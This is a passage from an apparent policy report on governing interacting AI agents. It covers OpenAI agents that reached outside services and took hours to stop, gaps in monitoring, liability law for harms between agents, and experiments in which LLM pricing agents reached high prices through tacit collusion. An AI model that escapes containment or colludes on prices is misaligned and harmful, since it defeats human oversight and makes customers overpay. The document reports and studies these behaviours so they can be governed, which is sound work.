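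The wider pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, takes the episode as evidence that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This is fair, but the upgrades had not failed completely. In May and June, OpenAI took weeks to recognise what it was seeing. In September, a person was looking at the alert within 20 minutes, and the delay was in stopping the problem.

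The monitoring was not fully reliable either. When OpenAI looked further, it found other agents that had reached outside services and alerts that understated how serious this was. Mediafax reports that reviewers sometimes assumed an agent had failed to get out if it had not found the information it was looking for. A company that judges near misses only by their results will make the same mistake.

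The failure strengthened calls for laws that require a kill switch, a reliable way to shut down a dangerous model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that American lawmakers are pushing for such a law. California's governor had already signed an order on 18 September to advance the idea and given an expert group two months to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

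A legal requirement to have a switch would not have prevented the September failure, since OpenAI already had one. The law would also need to require regular tests of the switch under realistic conditions and specify who must act if it fails. When agents belong to different owners, the law would need to set out who may stop whose agents. The bank can block its own payments, but it would need a contract or a legal power to halt the supplier's sales agent, and the supplier would reasonably want compensation for a mistaken halt.

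### Who investigates afterwards

METR has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents. The Decoder reports that these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether copies of a model colluded, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned repairs address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

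The Hugging Face investigation met part of this standard. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and state that they disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also admit that they considered, while drafting the report, whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

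Their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June. A commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks acknowledges some value in voluntary disclosure but objects that outside scrutiny began only after the company had detected the incident and defined its scope.

An incident involving several companies' agents would be harder to investigate by invitation. One company could let investigators in while another refused, perhaps because its records would expose it to claims for damages. Investigators would need a legal right to obtain records from every company involved, including deployers and marketplaces. The companies would also need to keep those records, with matching times and identifiers, so that investigators could reconstruct what the agents did together.

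## Assigning liability when harm comes from an interaction

Even if investigators can reconstruct what the agents did, a court still has to decide who pays. In this hypothetical case, the manufacturer, the supplier and the bank are all in Germany. The purchasing agent and the sales agent again read the order form's deadline field differently, so the supplier plans to dispatch the bearings on 1 June instead of delivering them that day. The journey takes five days. The bank's payment agent then holds the payment for another five days because it has never paid this account before, and the sales agent doesn't release the goods until the money arrives.

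The bearings arrive ten days late. The manufacturer has enough spare bearings for five days, so its production line stands idle for the other five, costing it 180,000 euros a day, or 900,000 euros in total. The spare bearings would have covered either delay alone, so no single agent's output explains the loss.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If either delay had not happened, there would have been no loss, so each is a cause of the whole 900,000 euros. This calculation gives no basis for choosing how to divide the sum.

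### What the manufacturer would have to prove

The manufacturer generally bears the burden of proof, so gaps in the records count against it.

| Route | What the manufacturer must prove | Missing record that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the supplier | The supplier promised an arrival date and missed it, and the delay stopped the line | The form's definition of "deadline" and the agents' messages about it |
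| Contract with the bank | The hold broke the account's terms | The payment agent's reason for the hold |
| Contract with the purchasing agent's vendor | The agent fell short of what the vendor promised | The version and instructions in use that day |
| Negligence | A company owed the manufacturer a duty of care and broke it, which caused the loss | Tests, settings and warnings from before the order |
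| Product liability | A defect, a kind of damage that the law covers, and a causal link | None, because EU rules exclude this kind of loss |

The manufacturer's best chance of compensation is its contract with the supplier, because contract law covers purely financial losses. The supplier can't defend itself just by saying that its software read the date differently. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a message's meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand it, not on how a computer processes it. But if both readings of "deadline" are reasonable and nobody kept the definition, the manufacturer can't show that the supplier promised an arrival date.

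The bank will probably rely on terms that let it check unfamiliar accounts. Some banks also refuse to cover losses that customers' agents cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their credentials would bear the losses.

A negligence claim is weak even with perfect records, because German law rarely compensates purely financial loss outside a contract, and California's courts take a similar approach.

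### Rules that assume a chain of command

Anita Srinivasan argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026 that liability law assumes a known chain of command, in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. A coordinating agent can break this chain by choosing other companies' agents while it works, so that no person selected the combination. She thinks this creates problems for three doctrines.

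Under the component parts doctrine in American law, the maker of a sound part is usually not liable if another company builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker substantially participated in that work. The company that assembles the product is liable for the whole product. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed parts. If an agent picks its helpers during a task, it is unclear whether its developer has "assembled" anything.

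Under *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Employers often have to pay for acts they never authorised, and even for some they forbade, so Srinivasan is too strict in saying that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. A more basic obstacle to applying the doctrine to AI is that an AI agent is not an employee. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that existing law treats AI like any other object that can cause harm.

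*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes adapting the rule on employer liability. Under that rule, an employer is liable for harm an employee causes on a detour, which is a small departure from the job, but not on a frolic, in which the employee goes off on private business. The paper would apply this distinction to agents that drift from their task, and would use the log of their interactions to find where they departed from it. After a frolic, a victim can still sue the employee, but an agent has no money. The paper also relies on strict product liability in such cases. Neither idea helps much with the bearings, because no agent drifted from its task.

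Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the full sum from any one of several liable parties. The party that pays must then recover the others' shares from them. Srinivasan argues that courts need to know what each developer contributed, and that few systems record what passes between agents. The lack of records is a serious problem for dividing damages between developers. It matters less to a claimant who has already shown that two companies are liable for the same harm, because the claimant can collect from either one and leave the companies to divide the damages.

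### How courts already handle many contributors

Courts have relaxed the rules of proof when a claimant could not know who was responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not tell who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court let his case proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and left it to them to explain what had happened.

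In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and doctors could not establish which employer's fibres had caused the cancer. Britain's House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable.

These cases weaken the claim that courts can't assign liability without a clear chain of events. But the hunters and the employers had all done something wrong, and the patient's injury was of a kind that seldom happens without carelessness. In the bearings purchase, the bank's hold was a sensible precaution against fraud, and late deliveries happen even to careful companies. Complete logs might show that everyone acted reasonably, leaving what Reid and colleagues call "no decisive contributor against whom recourse can run".

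Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute closer to this one in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the deals. The majority decided whether they could stand by asking what the programmer of the profiting software had known when he wrote it. It found that he had not known of any mistake and that the exchange had broken its contract by cancelling. This method suited programs that always give the same output for the same input, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose developer can't predict what it will agree to.

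Srinivasan's argument is strongest when the claimant can't identify a defendant. If the bank's agent had passed part of the job to an anonymous agent from a public registry, the manufacturer might not know whom to sue. Agent IDs would help in that case, but they would not make a reasonable act wrongful.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

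Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill added, suggests that all three do, because it covers any defendant whose AI allegedly caused the harm. It doesn't specify how they should divide the loss. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault.

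If the bearings purchase had taken place in California, the bank could argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake about the date. The supplier could argue that the line would have kept running if not for the bank's hold. Neither argument relies on the defense that AB 316 bars. AB 316 also creates no new right to compensation, so the manufacturer would still need a valid claim under another rule.

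### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability makes a company pay for harm from its defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems, for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company that develops an agent counts as its manufacturer, whether the agent runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud.

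None of this helps recover the 900,000 euros. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) allows only natural persons to claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. The recitals (explanatory clauses) of the adopted text confirm that purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability.

The Directive is much more useful if someone gets hurt. Suppose the agents had misunderstood the bearings' load rating instead of a date, and a bearing failed in one of the manufacturer's lifts and injured a tenant. The tenant could claim against the manufacturer without mentioning the agents, because a manufacturer is liable for defective parts that it builds into its products. The manufacturer would then have to seek a contribution from other companies under national law.

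A claim against the agents' developers would be harder. An agent counts as a component of another product only if that product's maker supplied, authorised or consented to the connection, and merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. Two agents that connect through an open protocol would therefore usually be separate products, and the tenant would have to show that at least one was defective.

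Some rules would make liability easier to assign. When judging a product, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Under the recitals, a developer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The developer also cannot reduce its liability to the victim by pointing to someone else's contribution, whereas AB 316 may allow this. It can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may often use this defence for failures that appear only when agents interact, although member states can restrict it.

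### Evidence and late national laws

Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The tenant would not have to explain how the AI worked. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

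These rules are less helpful when the evidence belongs to a company that the claimant hasn't sued. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a hearing in April at which the consumer federation's representative criticised the German government's bill for omitting third-party disclosure. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, doubted that a national parliament had the power to add it. The tenant might therefore have to sue every company whose agent took part just to obtain the records.

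A court cannot order a company to hand over a log it never kept. A product without logging is presumed defective only if the law required it to keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require logging in high-risk systems, but the purchasing agent probably isn't one.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their own versions of the Directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 other countries under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. The count seems to predate Germany's new law, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

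People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules. National versions also differ. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which makes claims easier to prove.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Such claims therefore depend on national law, as Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

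The proposal covered companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had influenced an AI system's output. This presumption could have helped the manufacturer if it had found a careless defendant, but a reasonable fraud check would still not have counted as careless.

Some lawmakers want to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her argument is stronger for prevention than for compensation, because the Act sets duties and fines but doesn't give victims a right to damages.

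### Mandatory logs

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Much of the technology exists, since the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for tracing agents' actions.

Such a law could also strengthen the Product Liability Directive. If keeping the log were a mandatory safety requirement, an injured person could use a missing log to trigger the presumption that the product was defective.

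In the bearings purchase, though, the log might show "deadline: 1 June" on both sides but not what either side meant by it. The log would need to include the form's definitions as well as the messages. Even then, it would help the manufacturer only if the definition supported its reading of the date.

### A default liable party

Another remedy is to make one named party pay unless it can show that someone else should. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is liable, and offers joint liability and dividing liability by fault as alternatives. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes assigning liability for harm with diffuse causes to a responsible person, without trying to separate the causes.

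Road freight offers a precedent. Under the CMR convention of 1956, a customer whose goods pass through several carriers under a single contract can sue the first carrier, the last one, or the one in charge when the loss or delay occurred. If nobody can establish which carrier was responsible, they share the cost of compensation in proportion to their fees. The customer doesn't have to work out who was at fault before suing, and the carriers know the rule in advance. But the carriers agreed to join a single contract, and the operators of interacting AI agents may never do that.

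Presuming that the coordinator is liable suits a team of agents working on one job, but not the bearings purchase, where the buyer, seller and bank each act for themselves. The purchasing agent started that transaction, but presuming that the manufacturer running it is liable would leave the manufacturer responsible for its own loss. Presuming that the agent's developer is liable would make the developer pay for the effects of a bank's fraud check.

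*Delegation Rights* (2026) offers a better principle: place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. If the companies had traded on a marketplace, the responsible party might be its operator, which could easily have defined "deadline" once for everyone. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that allowing unrestricted interaction between agents is a safety decision by the platform and should be subject to a duty of care. However, an operator facing large claims might exclude small traders or unfamiliar agents.

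### Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund

Compulsory liability insurance ensures that a liable company can pay, as it does for drivers. But the insurer pays only if the company is liable, so a manufacturer that lost production would get nothing if nobody was at fault. The manufacturer could insure against its own losses, but then it would be paying for the protection even though it was the victim.

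A compensation fund can pay injured people without anyone being found liable. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use such schemes for people who can't otherwise obtain compensation, preferably without using public money. Germany's consumer federation wants a fund similar to the one protecting package travellers, if future incidents show a need. To help businesses like the manufacturer, lawmakers would have to create a broader scheme, probably financed by a levy on companies that develop or run agents.

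Insurers and funds both have difficulty covering failures that happen together. In another invented example, 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing 900,000 euros. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms claim in a typical year, and the total is 90 million euros and rarely exceeds 120 million. If the firms' agents share a flaw that strikes all of them once a century, the average annual cost is the same, but the bill in that year is 9 billion euros. A fund would need reserves or a state guarantee to cover it. The fund should also charge careless firms more, or its members would have less reason to prevent losses.

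### Treating a group of agents as one agent

The most radical remedy would make the group itself liable. The philosopher Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, says in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that a system counts as an agent if it represents its environment, has goals, and can interact with its environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't.

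List thinks corporate law may offer a template for AI. When a company causes harm, it is sometimes impossible to hold any particular employee or director responsible. Corporate liability addresses this problem by making the company pay. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also uses the firm as a precedent for groups of AI agents. List acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, since a court can take a company's assets but it is unclear how to sanction an AI system.

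The three agents in the bearings purchase are probably not a group agent by his own test. They had no common goal beyond completing a sale, and they didn't share an understanding of the date. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer, but the law has less need for the concept in such cases, because one company ran all the agents and was already the obvious defendant.

Critics also object that group liability could let people escape responsibility. A company could place its agents in a legal entity with almost no money and leave victims to sue that entity. Businesses already use shell companies this way, and courts are often reluctant to hold the owners liable. Lawmakers could require the entity to carry insurance and keep its owners and developers liable. The entity would then add little except a source of money for victims, which a compensation fund could provide without creating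 a new legal person.

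## Applying competition and financial rules to agents that trade

If several suppliers' sales agents settle on a high price for bearings, every customer pays a little more and perhaps none of them notices. By contrast, a company whose production line stops knows it has lost money, even if it can't prove who caused the loss. The AI laws described so far don't forbid agents from settling on a high price, but defenders of existing law reply that other laws can. Competition authorities have policed the joint conduct of independent companies for more than a century, and financial regulators were dealing with automated traders long before language models could trade.

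### How a price can stay high without a message

Suppose two suppliers make identical bearings at a cost of 10 euros per unit, and each round's price in euros equals 100 minus the total number of units they make that round. If each supplier chooses its most profitable output given what the other makes, each makes 30 units. The price is 40 euros, and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900 euros. If they instead limit their combined output to 45 units, or 22.5 each, the price rises to 55 euros and each earns 1,012.50 euros.

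However, each supplier then has a reason to produce more. If one stays at 22.5 units and the other makes q, the other earns q × (67.5 − q), which is highest when q is 33.75.

| Output | Price | First supplier earns | Second supplier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units each | 40.00 | 900.00 | 900.00 |
| 22.5 units each | 55.00 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |
| First makes 33.75, second makes 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139.06 | 759.38 |

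In a single round, the first supplier gains 126.56 euros by abandoning restraint, so the high price should collapse. But suppose the rounds repeat, and both suppliers go back to 30 units for good after any such move. The supplier that abandoned restraint then earns 112.50 euros less in every later round than it would have with continued restraint, and is worse off overall after two such rounds. Restraint pays as long as a supplier values each round's profit at 53 percent or more of the previous round's. An agent that changes its prices every hour easily meets this condition, because the next round is only an hour away.

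The suppliers don't need to exchange messages to raise the price. One can cut its output to 22.5 units and wait, which costs it 56.25 euros in a round where the other stays at 30. The other sees the price rise and may follow. If either later produces more, the price falls, so the other can tell. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each round, it earns the two suppliers a combined 225 euros more and costs their customers 787.50 euros, partly because some customers stop buying. The arithmetic shows only that the high price can last. Competing at 30 units each is just as stable, so we need evidence to know which outcome real agents reach.

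### Higher margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from pricing software that predates language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software arrived. Because stations that choose to adopt software may also differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which a single station does not control.

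According to Assad's earlier working paper, adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted it but rose by 28 percent when both did. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor nearby, so the pattern suggests that competition had weakened.

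The German fuel study doesn't prove a cartel. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted pricing software. They did not see the software's instructions, and they knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively. German stations have to report price changes to a public body, which passes the data to consumer apps. This helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets a rival's software detect a price cut within minutes.

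### Pricing experiments with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether general-purpose models would do the same. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not exchange messages.

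In this market a unit costs $1 to make, competing firms would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. The first included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

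The effect has persisted with more capable models. In February 2026, the researchers ran the first prompt in another 21 markets with GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79 (median $1.72). *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a pilot with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in which three of five markets reached prices near the monopoly level within 30 rounds. The other two also stayed above the monopoly price. Five markets are too few to estimate how often this happens.

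Better instructions may not stop a well-meaning company's agents from colluding. In 2025, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory makes collusion harder to sustain. Average prices barely changed, and the agents wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Companies also have a reason to keep adjusting their instructions until profits rise. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automated that process and found that the resulting agents colluded more steadily, even in markets new to them.

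How much agents raise prices depends heavily on the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22 percent with two patient agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. In the bearings example, going from two sellers to five raises the required patience from 53 to 64 percent, which an agent that reprices hourly would still meet. The difficulty for larger groups therefore seems to be finding a common price. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error. However, Fish and colleagues found high prices when two GPT-4 agents had different prompts, so small differences between products may not protect customers.

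These experiments use simple markets with a fixed set of sellers. They are good evidence that agents can reach high prices without being told to, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in markets with many sellers, changing costs and customers who bargain.

### High prices without an enforced cartel

A high price can have causes other than collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to a price cut, so high prices alone cannot prove it. If one agent cuts its price and the other does nothing, no threat of retaliation is keeping the price high, and the agents may just have misread their market.

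Fish and colleagues found some evidence of a threat of retaliation. They reset their simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose by about 4 cents on average, so the prospect of retaliation influences the agents' pricing. But the retaliation they measured was mild. With the first prompt, an agent followed a 10-cent cut by its rival with an average cut of about 1 cent in the next round. This average mostly reflects small price changes and might understate the response to a large cut, but it is much milder than the punishment in the bearings example.

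Other results also suggest error. Some GPT-4 agents charged more than a monopolist would, which loses money for everyone. In the GPT-6-Luna pilot, replacing one or both firms in the colluding markets with new agents usually ended the collusion, but only because the new agents started with even higher prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of language-model agents approach the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, and treats collusion as only one possible reason. However, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that the four largest of five GPT-4 firms kept their output below the competitive level although they had an accessible way to find that level, and interprets this as a sign of deliberate restraint. That evidence comes from three runs with an old model.

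Customers pay too much whether trading agents collude or merely misread the market, but the remedies differ. Better information or a more capable model might correct a misreading, but it could make real collusion worse, because an agent that understands its market better can also detect and punish a price cut more precisely. A regulator can't distinguish the two problems from sales records alone. It would need to test the agents by cutting one firm's price and watching how the other responds.

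### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries treats agreements differently from independent decisions. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", which require some form of contact or coordination between companies. Two suppliers that watch each other's public prices and independently decide to match them normally don't break either rule.

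Competition law lets firms respond to each other's prices, as long as they don't agree on them, because responding to a rival's price is part of competing. A court could hardly order a supplier to set its price as if it had not seen anyone else's. The rule worked reasonably well because human managers usually found it hard to sustain high prices without communicating, which leaves evidence. Agents that reach the same result by watching prices leave no comparable evidence, and their owners may not know it has happened.

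Existing law still covers much of this conduct. If suppliers agree to use agents to keep prices up, the agents are the means of carrying out an ordinary cartel. American prosecutors established this in 2015, when a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices using software. Companies also can't expect much leniency if they claim ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

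Some authorities can also act without proving an agreement. Since 2023, Germany's cartel office has been able to order remedies after an inquiry into a sector, even if no company has broken the law. This power suits tacit collusion between agents better than prosecution does, because the office can focus on repairing the market. But the process is slow, and the office must first suspect that something is wrong.

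### What AB 325 and recent cases change

California's *AB 325* (2025) amended the state's competition law, the Cartwright Act, effective January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

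The definition of a common pricing algorithm is broad. If two bearing suppliers use the same vendor's sales agent and it reads competitors' prices, the agent could well qualify. Using it would be unlawful only if the suppliers also conspired or someone coerced one of them. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that the law does not affect companies that use their own pricing tools. Lawmakers also considered banning algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, but they dropped the proposal (Morgan Lewis, 2025). That ban would not have covered agents that read only public prices.

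The procedural change may matter more. A plaintiff in federal court generally has to plead facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, but in a Cartwright Act case it is now enough to plead a plausible conspiracy. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes this as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard. A manufacturer that suspects its suppliers of colluding could therefore get further into a lawsuit and obtain their agents' instructions and logs. If those show only that each supplier told its agent to maximise long-run profit, the case would probably still fail.

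Recent federal cases make a similar distinction. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to reject its recommendations, and the plaintiffs did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another. The Justice Department's case against RealPage concerned software that used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current non-public data to set rents and would train its models on non-public data only if it was at least a year old. Both cases concern a shared product or pooled data, which separate agents that watch public prices do not have.

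Competition law may also miss harm to buyers who use agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. A buyer could then overpay even if the sellers compete hard with each other.

### The Flash Crash and the rules that followed

Financial regulators have more experience with a different danger, price swings caused by automated traders. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points.

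The official investigation traced the fall to a chain of reactions. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Other traders saw the fall and withdrew, leaving few buyers. The exchange's system then paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, but some shares then traded at absurd prices, including one cent.

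Researchers still disagree about how much the large order contributed to the crash, and a court later convicted a trader who had placed misleading orders that day. Whatever the large order's effect, the program followed its instructions, and testing it alone would not have produced a crash.

The United States revised its trading halts after 2010. During most of the trading day, exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they stop trading for the rest of the day. Separate limits stop a single share from trading too far from its recent price. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, and it works even if nobody understands the traders' software.

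Pre-trade limits act earlier. A broker that gives clients access to an exchange must check their orders automatically and block any that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, so a trader with a faulty program can't switch them off. The rule still depends on firms applying it properly. In 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its own checks were inadequate.

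System-wide stress tests come closest to testing a whole population. The Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same severe shock. It worked out how their combined responses would affect prices, asked the firms to respond again, and published the results in 2024. Because the Bank sees all the plans, the test can reveal when firms unknowingly plan to sell the same bonds. But the test relies on people predicting how their firm will behave, which they may not be able to do if its agents adapt to the market.

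### What financial regulators say about agents that act alike

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created to watch for risks that spread across borders, proposed non-binding practices for financial firms. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, these include limits on what agents may do and human approval for transactions above a threshold. CNA also cites a survey in which 52 percent of financial firms reported using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots.

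An approval threshold, like the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, misses small actions that add up. Suppose a person must approve any sale above £100,000. If 10,000 agents each sell £50,000 of shares in response to the same news, they sell £500 million without anyone having to approve a trade.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden described a financial system in which AI agents devise and carry out trading strategies. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers. The Bank of England is studying this herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. It is also considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models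 caused a meltdown.

Breeden's speech also weakens the claim that existing rules are enough. The Bank had insisted for years that they were, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, but she said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and called it unrealistic to expect a person to check every action. In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had named two further dangers, collusion and a loss of willing buyers and sellers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment examined agents at different institutions that respond to similar information.

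These are warnings about what could happen. Breeden said investors still use AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called cyberattacks using advanced AI the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through technology they share, which is another way similar systems can fail together.

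### What these tools need

The financial tools work because most share trading passes through known venues, only licensed firms have direct access to them, and a supervisor can demand those firms' records. Many markets where agents might trade have none of these features.

| Tool | What it needs | Bearings marketplace | Agents that meet on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A venue and a price to watch | The operator can pause its own site, but buyers can go elsewhere | Nobody can call a halt |
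| Pre-trade limit | A gatekeeper that every order must pass | The operator can impose one | A bank or card network can block the payment, but not the deal |
| System-wide stress test | A list of participants and a power to question them | The operator can make it a condition of membership, for its own members | No such list exists |
| Competition enforcement | Identifiable companies and usually an agreement | Available, but tacit collusion mostly escapes | Available in law, but hard to use against unknown sellers |

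The tools also cover different failures. A halt would help with the price swings that arise when many purchasing agents switch suppliers at once. Tacit collusion would never trigger a halt, because the price stays steady. Only someone who knew the suppliers' costs could tell that a price of 55 euros should be 40.

Halts also do more harm outside finance. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital may need a delivery today. An operator would have to exempt urgent orders, and agents might then learn to mark every order as urgent.

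The defenders of existing law are therefore right about agents that trade shares through licensed brokers, and about companies that use agents to carry out an agreement. Their reply is weakest for ordinary commerce, such as the bearings purchase, because no financial supervisor watches the market for bearings.

### Patchwork AGI and controlled markets

One response is to build the missing institutions. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025 and later revised, proposes controlled markets for agents. Besides prices, they are concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. They call this a patchwork AGI.

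Several AI agents could together produce a financial report that none could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. If enough agents can find, hire and pay one another, the range of tasks that some combination of them can do might eventually match a person's. Cost also favours using many specialised agents, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and companies won't pay for the best model every time.

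This could happen without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model against a threshold, but a network has no release date, and a better program for distributing tasks could suddenly make it more capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

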